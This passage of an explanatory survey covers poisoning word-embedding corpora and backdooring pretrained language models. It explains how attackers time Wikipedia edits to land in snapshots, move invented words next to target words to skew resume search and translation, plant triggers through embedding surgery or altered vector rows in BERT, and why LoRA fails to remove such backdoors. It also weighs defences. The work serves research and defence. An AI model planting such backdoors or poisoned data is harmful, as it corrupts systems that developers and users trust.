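An attacker with only a sample of the corpus did as well as one with the whole corpus, getting 79 sources into the top ten instead of 72, a difference that may well be chance. It also mattered little whether the attacker's training settings matched the victim's. In the second row, the attacker used vectors half as long as the victim's and a wider window.

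The attack worked much less well when the attacker planned for the wrong algorithm. Moving from near the middle of the vocabulary to place 110 is a large change, and Schuster and colleagues count it as a successful transfer. But in 89 of the 100 cases, the attack would not have affected a search engine that looks up only the ten nearest neighbours. It might still affect a classifier, which depends on the vector's general position, because the cosine similarity between source and target rose by an average of 0.38.

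The attack also transferred to a mixed corpus. The victim trained GloVe on samples of Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, while the attacker had only Wikipedia. The mixed corpus was about a fifth of the size of Wikipedia, so Schuster and colleagues reduced the budget in proportion, to 250. The median rank was 2, and 68 sources reached the top ten.

If every number in the earlier example doubles, the entry is still 0.69, but 20 more co-occurrences raise it to only 1.08 instead of 1.36. An attacker would therefore need roughly 100 times as much text to move a common word in a corpus 100 times as large. This doesn't apply to an invented word, because all its occurrences come from the attacker. Its entries depend on how those occurrences are divided among context words and on how common each context word is, and neither changes as the corpus grows. The word only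 has to appear often enough to enter the vocabulary, although a larger corpus may raise that threshold.

### Getting the text into Wikipedia

In all these tests, the researchers put the sequences straight into the training file. A real attacker has to publish them somewhere and keep them there until someone collects the corpus. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but other editors often reverse bad edits within minutes.

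Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how such edits could still get into training data. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages, so people who build datasets download complete snapshots. If a bad edit is present when the snapshot process copies an article, it stays in that snapshot even after editors remove it from the live page.

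At the time, English Wikipedia produced snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Its start time was public and its speed hardly changed, so anyone could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a particular article. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes, although uncertainty about the true copying times could add another half hour to the error.

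Carlini and colleagues then measured how long bad edits lasted between January 2021 and June 2022. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Combining this with the errors in timing, they conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have entered the English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often easier targets because the snapshot process copied them faster and more predictably.

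These figures come from records of past edits, because vandalising Wikipedia for the study would have been unethical. They are based on the assumption that editors would treat the attacker's text like any other bad edit, and they don't account for blocked accounts or limits on how fast one person can edit. On the other hand, they include only one attempt per article by the attacker.

Wikipedia's limits on editing could prevent the attack on word vectors. If each edit contained one sequence and 6.5% of edits survived, getting 1,250 sequences into a snapshot would take about 19,000 edits in roughly a day. Editors and automatic limits would probably stop this long before it was finished. Putting more sequences into each edit would require fewer edits but make each one more conspicuous. Carlini and colleagues call their attack practical because other kinds of poisoning need only a very small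 share of a dataset, but they did not test whether anyone could make so many edits unnoticed.

A slower attack may be more realistic. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers could choose less active articles or make changes that look valid to a human reader. An attacker who added plausible sentences to obscure articles over several months would not need to predict the time of a snapshot, but keeping the sentences plausible would limit which words they could put together.

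### Wikipedia's snapshots since 2023

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from an attacker whose edits stay up for 2.5 hours, the average. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversals that trusted editors made in the meantime. By their figures, editors catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would remove four-fifths of the vandalism that would otherwise get through. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared.

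The snapshot system has since changed. Wikimedia's download page now describes the snapshots as monthly, marks the old text files as obsolete and directs users to a new export. A reply in *SQL metadata files problem*, a bug report from The Anome, confirms that the accompanying database tables now come out only on the 1st of the month.

The copying method is also new. According to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker, the new export draws on a stored table of page contents. A design note on the same tracker describes how this table receives recent revisions from a stream of page-change events, and how a further step looks for missing or incorrect revisions.

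The predictions from 2023 relied on a process that went through the articles in sequence over many hours. An export from a stored table doesn't need that process, so the old way of calculating when an article will be copied has probably stopped working. The vulnerability may remain, however. If an export uses the latest version of every page at one fixed moment, it will include any bad edit still in place then, and an attacker might find a single cut-off easier to predict than millions of separate copying times. A waiting period would protect against this however the pages are copied.

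Developers who train embeddings can create such a waiting period themselves. Wikimedia also exports the full revision history, which records both bad edits and their reversal. A developer could use this history to select a version of each article that had stood for at least a day, though this would require processing much more data.

The new exports come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file that lets a developer confirm that a download matches the published original. It detects altered or damaged copies, but not vandalised articles that were already in the original.

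### Web pages and social media

Attacks are easier when attackers own the page or write their own posts. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy of a page to compare it with and no trusted curator to catch malicious changes. Dataset builders could accept only content that appears on many sites, but an attacker could then set up more sites.

Reddit is a major source for the 2025 GloVe vectors. Its moderators can remove posts, but an attacker there writes new posts instead of altering an article that other people watch. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

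## What poisoned word vectors did to search, entity recognition and translation

Moving one word next to another in an embedding causes harm only when a program uses the result, so Schuster and colleagues tested poisoned vectors in three programs. The first was a search engine for resumes, which looks up a word's neighbours. The second was a recogniser of company names in tweets, which uses the vectors as input to a classifier. The third was a system that translates single words by mapping their vectors into another language's space.

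### Resume search

The search engine adds the nearest neighbours of each query word to the query, so a search for "programmer" also finds resumes that contain "developer" but not "programmer".

A dishonest applicant can exploit this by inventing a word and putting it in a resume. The applicant also adds text to the embedding's training corpus so that the embedding places the invented word near a word recruiters search for. When recruiters search for that word, the search engine automatically adds the invented one to the query, and only the applicant's resume contains it.

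Schuster and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 resumes, 700 queries and 18 target words. With GloVe, the invented word became its target's nearest neighbour for 17 of the 18 targets, and the attack needed about 661 added sequences per word. With skip-gram, the attack succeeded for only 7 of the 18, using about 215 sequences.

The skip-gram attack failed more often, but it used a third as much text. The attack adds only as much text as it estimates it needs, so it probably stopped too early for skip-gram. The test doesn't show how many more words the attack would have moved with 661 sequences.

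The median rank of the attacker's resume rose from 88 to 1 for single-word queries and from 103 to 6 for whole queries. The effect is weaker in longer queries because their other words still raise the rank of resumes that match them, but sixth place out of 2,000 would usually be on the first page of results.

The way search engines weight words probably explains why one extra word is so powerful. A common rule gives each word the weight log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word), because a rare word narrows the search more than a common one. Among 2,000 resumes, a word found in 400 gets a weight of log 5 ≈ 1.6, while a word found in a single resume gets log 2,000 ≈ 7.6, so one match on the invented word can outweigh four matches on ordinary ones.

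A simple precaution would be for the search engine to add only words that occur in, say, ten or more resumes. A lone applicant's invented word would then have no effect, however close its vector was to the target. It would also remove some useful rare terms, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who moved the vector of an existing word that many resumes contain.

### Company names in tweets

Schuster and colleagues used a proximity objective to make an entity recogniser overlook company names in tweets. They compared a full model, which combines word vectors with other text features, with one that uses only the vectors. In a second test, they tried to make the recognisers find more company names. The table shows how many of about 65 names each model recognised.

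| Attacker's goal | Model | Clean vectors | Poisoned vectors |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hide company names | Full model | 12 | 6 |
| Hide company names | Vectors only | 5 | 1 |
| Expose company names | Full model | 7 | 25 |
| Expose company names | Vectors only | 0 | 18 |

When the attacker hid names, the overall F1 score barely moved, so a developer who checked only that score would have noticed nothing.

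The second test is harder to interpret. The paper's prose and its table of attack targets differ on which words the attack targeted. The researchers also substituted the vectors directly, so the result shows how the recognisers respond to such vectors but is weaker evidence of what a complete attack through the corpus would achieve.

### How other features dilute the damage

The full model lost half of the names it had recognised, and the model without other features lost four-fifths. One explanation is that the other features made up for part of the damage. Suppose a simple recogniser marks a word as a company when this score is above zero:

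score = w · e + r

Here w · e is the contribution of the word's vector, and r is the contribution of everything else, such as capital letters or a list of known companies. If an attack lowers w · e from 1 to −1, a recogniser that uses only the vector misses the name. A recogniser that also uses other evidence still finds the name if r = 1.5, because the score falls from 2.5 to 0.5, but misses it if r = 0.5, because the score falls from 1.5 to −0.5.

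The score changes by −2 each time, with or without the other features. Those features protect a name by giving it a wider margin. They can also help during training, because a classifier with other evidence may learn smaller weights for the vectors, so the same displacement changes the score less.

The counts are too small to confirm this. If both models had been equally likely to lose any name, a gap at least as large as that between 6 of 12 and 4 of 5 would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The second test shows no dilution, since both models gained 18 names. If the full model narrowly misses a name, a small change in its vector is enough to get it recognised, so other features may offer little protection against an attacker who wants more names recognised.

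The tests by Raman and colleagues fit the general idea better, because their question-answering system kept most of its accuracy even with random graph vectors. However, they measured only average accuracy.

### Word translation

Embeddings can translate single words because words have similar relations to one another in different languages. "Gato" lies near the Spanish words for "fish" and "eat", much as "cat" lies near the English ones. A program can use a small bilingual dictionary to learn a matrix W that makes

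Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the vector of an English word and yᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word with the vector x, the program computes Wx and looks for the nearest word in the other language.

Schuster and colleagues used new words as the attacker's source words and tried to give each one the translation of a chosen target word. If an invented word lies next to "cat" in the English embedding, the program should translate it as "gato" in Spanish and "Katze" in German. The attacker doesn't need to touch any Spanish or German text. Developers often restrict W to a rotation, which preserves all angles, so that

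cos(Wx′, Wx) = cos(x′, x)

for the invented word's vector x′ and the target's vector x. The invented word is then exactly as close to the target after the mapping as before it.

The researchers counted only pairs that the system translated correctly, because an attacker can't use a translation that the system gets wrong. Among those pairs, a single poisoned embedding made the attacker's choice the first candidate in 72% of cases for Spanish, 58% for Italian and 51% for German. Each figure covers a different set of pairs, so they aren't a good basis for ranking the languages.

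In both translation and search, the attacker benefits from using an invented word, which could be a brand name, a slogan or a new slang term. The experiment gives much less evidence about changing the translation of an established word, or about systems that translate whole sentences with contextual encoders.

### Later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated these three experiments. *Exploring data and model poisoning attacks to deep learning-based NLP systems* is the closest in subject. It reports a preliminary test of poisoned word embeddings against a neural network for entity recognition, and argues that changes to a ready-made model are harder to detect than small changes to a task's training data, which are easy to recognise.

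In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) studied how political censorship affects word vectors. They compared word2vec vectors trained on Chinese Wikipedia with vectors trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that reviews edits before publication and is subject to censorship in China. They used each set of vectors to train three classifiers on the same 5,000 news headlines, which they had labelled by sentiment. They then tested the classifiers on more than 12,000 headlines containing politically sensitive words.

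The table shows the overall accuracy and the average gap between the two versions of each classifier. A negative gap means the classifier with Baidu Baike vectors rated the headlines more negatively.

| Measure | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | TextCNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy with Baidu Baike vectors (%) | 76.83 | 77.12 | 82.84 |
| Accuracy with Wikipedia vectors (%) | 76.29 | 76.68 | 81.60 |
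| Gap for headlines about freedom | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Gap for collective action | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Gap for the Communist Party | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gap for figures the party praises | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Classifiers were almost equally accurate with vectors from either encyclopedia, but they misclassified different headlines. Naive Bayes classed "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative when it used Baidu Baike vectors. With Wikipedia vectors, it classed the headline as positive, as the human labellers did.

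The gap for freedom was smallest in TextCNN, a neural network and the most accurate of the three classifiers. But more accurate classifiers were not consistently less exposed. The gap for praised figures was the same in all three, and in another comparison, between Wikipedia and the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the gap for freedom was larger in TextCNN (−0.12) than in the support vector machine (−0.08).

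A large shift in the vectors did not always change decisions much. Yang and Roberts also measured how much closer each group of words lay to positive words than to negative ones. The words for the Communist Party differed most between the encyclopedias, with effect sizes of 1.05 and 1.39 on two lists of positive and negative words, where 0.8 counts as large. Yet the gap for headlines about the party was at most 0.03. The words for freedom differed by 0.62 on one list and hardly at all on the other, but the gap for headlines about freedom reached 0.13. This is consistent with the linear rule, because a shift affects decisions only in the directions that the classifier uses.

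Nobody poisoned these corpora for the study, and they differ in far more than a few hundred sentences. Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, and Yang and Roberts say they can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences. The study shows that the political slant of a corpus can affect a classifier trained on neutral data, but not how little text an attacker would need.

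### Filtering text by perplexity

The attack in its basic form adds strings of unrelated words, so an obvious defence is to remove text that doesn't read like language. Schuster and colleagues tested a filter based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The filter computes the perplexity of each sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th word after reading the earlier ones. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings score high, and the filter discards everything above a threshold.

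To remove 80% of the attack sequences, the filter also had to discard 20% of the corpus, because real corpora contain lists, tables, names and fragments that a language model also rates as improbable. The attack for a single invented word used 661 sequences of at most 11 words, or about 7,300 words. Removing 80% of those from a corpus of 1.5 billion words would discard about 300 million words of genuine text, roughly 50,000 for each attack word removed. An attacker who expected the filter could add five times as many sequences, about 3,300, so that about 661 remained after filtering.

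Schuster and colleagues then built the attack text from word sequences already in the corpus. Against this version, the filter had to discard 70% of the corpus to remove 80% of the attack.

Such a filter barely protects an existing word and discards most of the corpus. It leaves 20% of the attack text and only 30% of the genuine text, so the ratio of attack text to genuine text is still two-thirds of what it was before filtering. Against the cruder sequences, the ratio falls to a quarter because 80% of the genuine text survives. For an invented word, the filter has to remove enough attack text to keep the word out of the vocabulary or disrupt its contexts.

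Newer language models have not made the method viable. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* examined biased answers planted in the data used to teach a model to follow instructions.

That 2025 paper reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for the planted answers and 14.1 for the harmless ones, so a perplexity filter would have removed harmless answers first. Similarly, no threshold separated clean samples from those poisoned by *PoisonedParrot* (2025), an attack that makes a language model reproduce copyrighted text. Removing most of the poison would have removed most of the clean data.

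Filters still catch poisoned text that isn't disguised. The poisoned samples in *Winter Soldier* (2025) were not designed to look natural, and a standard quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of them low quality. All three studies concern language models, but the filters inspect only the text, so fluent poison should also be much harder than gibberish to remove from the training data for word vectors.

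### What ordinary corpus cleaning removes

Before training on web pages, developers usually extract the main text and discard pages that look too short, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted text would survive this process if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the copies through the cleaning steps of Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models.

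Comments appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing them passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt to plant a comment on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but only 7.2% of pages passed even with their original comments. Most of the loss therefore came from filters that discard most comment pages anyway, and hardly any from detecting the poison. The filters evaluate whole documents, and the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, too few to change the result for most pages.

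An attacker can also avoid the first of the three hurdles by posting only on pages that accept comments, which raises the chance of success per comment to about 4%. At that rate, getting 661 sequences into a corpus would take about 17,000 comments with one sequence each. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from language models to word vectors. The planted comments were readable questions and answers, and strings of unrelated words might get through less often. Some websites would also block automated posting, which the simulation could not measure.

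Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. These measures don't depend on how natural the text sounds, so better writing alone would not defeat them. But they would also remove much of the informal language that makes web text useful for training embeddings.

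Another approach is to look for patterns across many examples, since an attack usually needs many that push in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for collections of captioned images. In tests on 19 attack configurations, it suppressed diverse attacks and kept more clean data than some competing defences. Adaptive attackers and false alarms on clean collections remain problems. A version for word vectors might look for a new word that suddenly appears hundreds of times alongside the same few words, but it could also flag the names of new products and public figures, which enter the language in much the same way.

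## Altered vectors and weights in released language models, from 2020

Schuster and colleagues had to predict the result of training when they poisoned a corpus, but an attacker who publishes a finished language model can change its vectors or weights directly. The change has to survive fine-tuning, though, because most people who download such a model train it further on their own data.

The first experiments mostly used BERT, an encoder from Google with about 110 million weights. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a static vector for each token in an embedding table. Twelve network layers then turn these vectors into contextual ones. BERT also puts a marker at the start of every text, and the marker's final vector, which has 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the text. To build a spam filter, a developer adds a small classifier that reads the summary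 vector, then fine-tunes the classifier and encoder together on labelled emails. An attacker can tamper with the embedding table, the layers above it, or both.

### Why fine-tuning may erase a backdoor

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attacker who publishes poisoned weights, perhaps as a copy of a well-known model or as a version for a specialised field. Once somebody has turned the model into a spam filter, the attacker can get an email past it by adding a trigger word.

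The obvious way to plant the backdoor is to train the model on texts that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. However, a neural network tends to lose old associations when it learns new ones. Let L_P be the model's error on the attacker's task and L_FT its error on the user's. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L_FT, so the attacker's error changes by approximately

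change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 1) and ∇L_FT = (−2, 1). The dot product is −5, so a fine-tuning step with η = 0.01 raises the attacker's error by 0.05. If ∇L_FT were (2, 1), the dot product would be 7, and fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor.

Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for gradients that point in opposing directions. Their attack minimises

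L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 5λ in the first case and zero in the second. An attacker without the user's data can compute ∇L_FT on a public dataset for a similar task. The penalty looks only one step ahead, though, and fine-tuning in these experiments took thousands of steps.

### Embedding surgery

Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding rows of rare words such as "cf", and the second part of the attack exploits this. Before the poisoned training begins, the attacker overwrites those rows with a vector that the model already associates with the desired label.

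To build this vector for positive sentiment, the attacker first trains a simple classifier on word counts, which gives each word a weight w for how strongly it indicates a positive text. The attacker then divides w by the logarithm of the word's rarity to favour common words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in other datasets. For example, a word with a weight of 2 that appears in one text in ten scores 2/log 10 ≈ 0.87, while a word with the same weight that appears in one text in a thousand scores 0.29. The attacker takes the ten highest-scoring words, typically words like "great" and "amazing", and averages their vectors from a clean model fine-tuned on the task. Kurita and colleagues call this replacement "embedding surgery".

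They tested the attack on classifying sentiment in film reviews and detecting toxic posts and spam, using five meaningless triggers. In each test, the user fine-tuned all of BERT's weights for three passes through clean data. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. "Ordinary poisoning" means training on triggered texts with neither refinement. The clean scores are accuracy for sentiment and F1 for the other tasks.

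| Task and attacker's data | Ordinary poisoning | With penalty | With penalty and surgery | Clean score, full attack | Clean score, no attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, same data as user | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment, IMDb reviews | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Toxic posts, same data | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic posts, Jigsaw data | 74.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
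| Spam, same data | 97.1 | 0.4 | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spam, Ling-Spam data | 97.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

The high rates for ordinary poisoning on spam are misleading, because the clean F1 score fell to 41.0, too low for anyone to keep using the filter. The full attack with Ling-Spam data also did enough damage to be noticed. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam was harder to disguise because the emails contain many other signs of spam, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers.

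For sentiment, ordinary poisoning often survived on its own. It also reached 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews. The refinements mattered more when the user fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches:

| Attacker's data for sentiment | Ordinary poisoning | Penalty only | Surgery only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as user | 39.5 | 50.5 | 38.6 | 63.1 |
| IMDb | 10.3 | 29.6 | 30.1 | 52.8 |
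| Yelp | 25.5 | 14.3 | 32.0 | 50.0 |
| Amazon | 14.7 | 10.3 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

With Yelp and Amazon data, the penalty alone did worse than ordinary poisoning. Ordinary poisoning combined with surgery reached 57.2% with Amazon data, slightly more than the full attack, so much of the resilience seems to come from the altered vectors. The higher learning rate weakened every version, but it also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model from 92.9% to 90.9%.

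Triggers can also be real names. Kurita and colleagues made the model rate any sentence as positive if it contained the name of one of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The attack succeeded every time, and the model was still 92% accurate on sentences without a trigger.

### Changing a single vector

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can poison a model by changing only one row of its embedding table. In BERT, that row is 768 numbers out of about 110 million.

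The attacker starts with a working classifier, inserts the trigger into many texts, and follows the gradient to find a vector for the trigger that makes the classifier output the desired label. Only the trigger's row in the embedding table changes. After each step, the attack rescales the row to its original length so it doesn't stand out. Predictions for text without the trigger stay exactly the same because the model never looks up the altered row.

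This also removes the need for data from the user's task. If the trigger works in almost any text, it will work in the user's texts too, so Yang and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia. The attacker still needs the finished classifier to compute the gradient. These are the results with Wikipedia text when the victim used the altered classifier without further training:

| Task | Attack success (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
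|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 100.00 | 92.55 | 92.55 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | 98.61 | 93.58 | 93.57 |
| Sentiment, Amazon | 99.94 | 97.03 | 97.00 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 100.00 | 91.56 | 91.56 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 100.00 | 91.41 | 91.38 |

When Yang and colleagues instead trained the whole model on the triggered Wikipedia text, its accuracy on SST-2 fell to 62.39% because training on unsuitable data changed so many weights. Changing only one embedding row could not do that much damage.

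The attack worked better on long reviews when the attacker trained the trigger's vector on long texts, because other words dilute the trigger's effect. A vector trained on SST-2, whose training samples average ten words, succeeded on only 73.11% of Amazon reviews. Training on Wikipedia passages of more than 200 words raised success above 90% on the datasets of longer reviews.

In a separate test, the attacker had a labelled sentiment dataset, either the user's own or a different one. The user then fine-tuned the altered model for three passes through clean sentiment data.

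| Attacker's data | User's data | One vector | Kurita and colleagues' full attack | Ordinary poisoning | Clean accuracy, one vector |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 92.43 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 100.00 | 99.53 | 94.16 | 93.23 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.84 | 98.11 | 98.59 | 93.47 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 98.33 | 98.21 | 34.60 | 93.70 |

Unpoisoned models scored 92.66% on SST-2 and 93.40% on IMDb. The altered vector therefore still worked after full fine-tuning, with no visible drop in scores. But the attacker and the user both worked on sentiment, so the direction associated with "positive" in the attacker's classifier was probably still associated with it in the user's. Yang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning with the version trained on Wikipedia text, or fine-tuning for a different task.

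### Backdoors for an unknown task

An attacker who publishes a general encoder may not know which task people will use it for, such as spam detection or sentiment analysis. Two groups avoided this problem by choosing an output vector instead of a label. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's original training and added a second objective, which made any text containing a chosen trigger produce a fixed summary vector. A classifier that uses only this vector therefore gives every text with that trigger the same label.

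Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, used two copies of the encoder. They froze the first as a reference and trained the second to match it on clean texts and to produce the chosen summary vector on triggered ones. They also trained the second copy to keep the other token vectors in a triggered text close to the reference, which preserves most of the model's behaviour.

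The attacker controls the vector but not the label that a later classifier assigns to it. Suppose spam emails have summary vectors near (1, −1) and legitimate ones near (−1, 1), and a positive score means spam. A classifier with weights (2, −1) and one with weights (1, −2) both separate these emails perfectly. But if the trigger produces (1, 1), the first classifier scores it 1 and marks the email as spam, while the second scores it −1 and lets the email through. The user's training data doesn't favor either classifier, because no ordinary email has a vector near (1, 1). Even a different random starting point can change the label, as Zhang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned the same model five times.

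Planting several triggers with different vectors makes the attack more likely to succeed. A second trigger that produces (−1, −1) scores −1 with the first classifier and 1 with the second, so one of the two triggers always works. This can fail if the classifier also adds a large constant to every score. For tasks with more labels, Shen and colleagues divided the summary vector into three blocks and filled each with either 1 or −1, giving eight combinations and so eight triggers. After fine-tuning, these covered on average 95% and 90% of the labels in two tasks with four labels, and 67.8% in a task with nine, where eight triggers could cover at most 89%. With sixteen triggers, average coverage of the nine labels rose to 82%.

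The attacker can learn which trigger produces which label only by trying the triggers on the finished system. This is easy if the system has a public interface, but much harder if a company uses the classifier internally and doesn't reveal its decisions.

### How well the fixed vectors survived

Zhang and colleagues reported high success rates after full fine-tuning, ranging for BERT from 91.9% to 100% over both labels of a sentiment, a toxicity and a spam task. Clean scores were within 0.4 points of an unpoisoned model's. These figures are the best result for each label, so they describe an attacker who can test all six triggers. When Shen and colleagues tested the released model, its triggers succeeded 31.0% of the time on average, ranging from 6.5% to 98.7%. Their own attack averaged 78.3% with the same symbols as triggers. They were comparing a rival method with their own, so an independent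 test would be more convincing.

Shen and colleagues preferred to count how many times they had to insert a trigger before the label changed, a number that depends on the length of the text. The table compares their attack with Kurita and colleagues' full method.

| User's task | Average length in words | Insertions, fixed vector | Insertions, Kurita and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
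| Sentiment, IMDb | 299 | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Abusive posts, Twitter | 37 | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Spam, Enron | 327 | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Spam, Ling-Spam | 884 | 6.17 | 8.85 |

The models in the last column learned their backdoor from SST-2, so the abuse and spam rows give results for tasks that were not used to train the backdoor. The fixed-vector attack is meant for this situation.

The attack also worked on named entity recognition, where the classifier reads the vector of every token. With the trigger "cf" in the text, a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on the names themselves fell from 98.47% to zero. The model treated most of the names as ordinary words.

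The amount of new data mattered more than the number of passes through it. Most triggers worked as well as before until the user trained on about 128,000 labelled samples, and the attack failed at 512,000. Training on the same 8,000 samples 25 times weakened the triggers at first, but later passes made little further difference. Shen and colleagues note that most public classification datasets on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, have fewer than 100,000 samples.

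The two studies differ on which triggers remain effective after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers already present in the user's data did much worse than rare ones, succeeding less than 20% of the time on the spam task. Shen and colleagues found that "the" remained effective even though it appeared 40,124 times in the user's data, and that it needed only 1.72 insertions on average. "Great" and "bad" appeared far less often but needed 8.40 and 14.8. This is probably because fine-tuning for sentiment changes how the model handles sentiment words but has little effect on how it handles "the". Frequency may therefore matter less than whether the user's task depends on the word.

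Other researchers also disagree about how well these backdoors survive further training. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) claim that models derived from their poisoned encoder keep the backdoor even after extensive further training. According to *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), which proposes a competing attack, earlier methods either succeed much less often after fine-tuning or do not work for every task.

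### Frozen and low-rank models

Fine-tuning every weight has become too expensive for many users of large models, and the cheaper alternatives leave more of an attacker's changes in place. In prompt tuning, the user freezes the model and trains only a few extra input vectors. *LMSanitator* (2023) points out that freezing the model keeps training from erasing a backdoor, and that several systems may share the same frozen model. Customers of an embedding service can't retrain the encoder at all. In *Is Embedding-as-a-Service Safe?* (2025), Bagwe, Zhang and colleagues report that their experimental backdoor in such a service worked across various user tasks.

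Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular compromise. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + sBA

If W is 768 by 768, B might be 768 by 8 and A 8 by 768, so the user trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The factor s scales the correction. A user who applies LoRA only to the network's layers also leaves the embedding table frozen, including any altered rows.

Researchers had blamed the small size of the correction for its failure to remove backdoors. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the correction is mainly too weak and points in the wrong directions. They analyse a linear classifier and ask when the correct label beats the attacker's on a triggered text. In simplified notation, this happens when

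s > β/(κ − τ) · σ_W/σ_BA

The two σ's are the largest singular values of W and BA, which measure the strength of each matrix's strongest pattern. β is the strength of the backdoor relative to W, κ is how strongly the correction supports the correct label, and τ is how much the trigger can interfere with that support. With β = 0.4, κ = 0.3, τ = 0.1 and W 20 times as strong as BA, s has to exceed 0.4/0.2 × 20 = 40. If W is only twice as strong, s only has to exceed 4.

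The formula requires β to be the backdoor's full strength, but Luong and Chen's assumption, as written, makes it only a minimum, and a stronger backdoor would need a larger s. A deep network is also more complicated than one linear layer. Still, their measurements fit the explanation, since the corrections in BERT and the similar encoder RoBERTa were far weaker than the original weights in every layer they examined.

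They suggest that the correction stays weak because the poisoned model already does the task well. A BERT model poisoned on one set of reviews scored 86.19% on another without fine-tuning, which leaves little for LoRA to learn. To make the correction learn more of the task, they randomly switch off some of the original weights during training. They also penalise overlap between the correction and the main patterns in W, and enlarge the correction afterwards. They report that this greatly reduces attack success while maintaining clean accuracy. They assume the attacker knows roughly what the user's task will be, so the results may not apply to fixed-vector backdoors.

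Fine-tuning all the weights is not a dependable alternative either, because backdoors often survived it in experiments by Kurita, Yang and their colleagues.

### Several words for one trigger

In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) revived the technique of altering embedding rows to attack large language models that generate text. They wanted one backdoor that people with different vocabularies could activate, for example with "truck" in American English or "lorry" in British English. Training a separate backdoor for each word takes time, and the model may forget the first while learning the second.

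EmbedX first searches for a "soft trigger", a vector that need not belong to any word. With the model frozen, the attack adjusts this vector until adding it to a text produces the attacker's output. It also limits how far the vector may change the input and tries to make the effect robust to small disturbances. The attack then trains the model to respond to the soft trigger while keeping the internal signals of poisoned texts similar to those of clean ones. Finally, the attacker moves the embedding rows of "truck", "lorry" and any other chosen words towards the soft trigger. Adding another word requires a new row but no retraining of the model.

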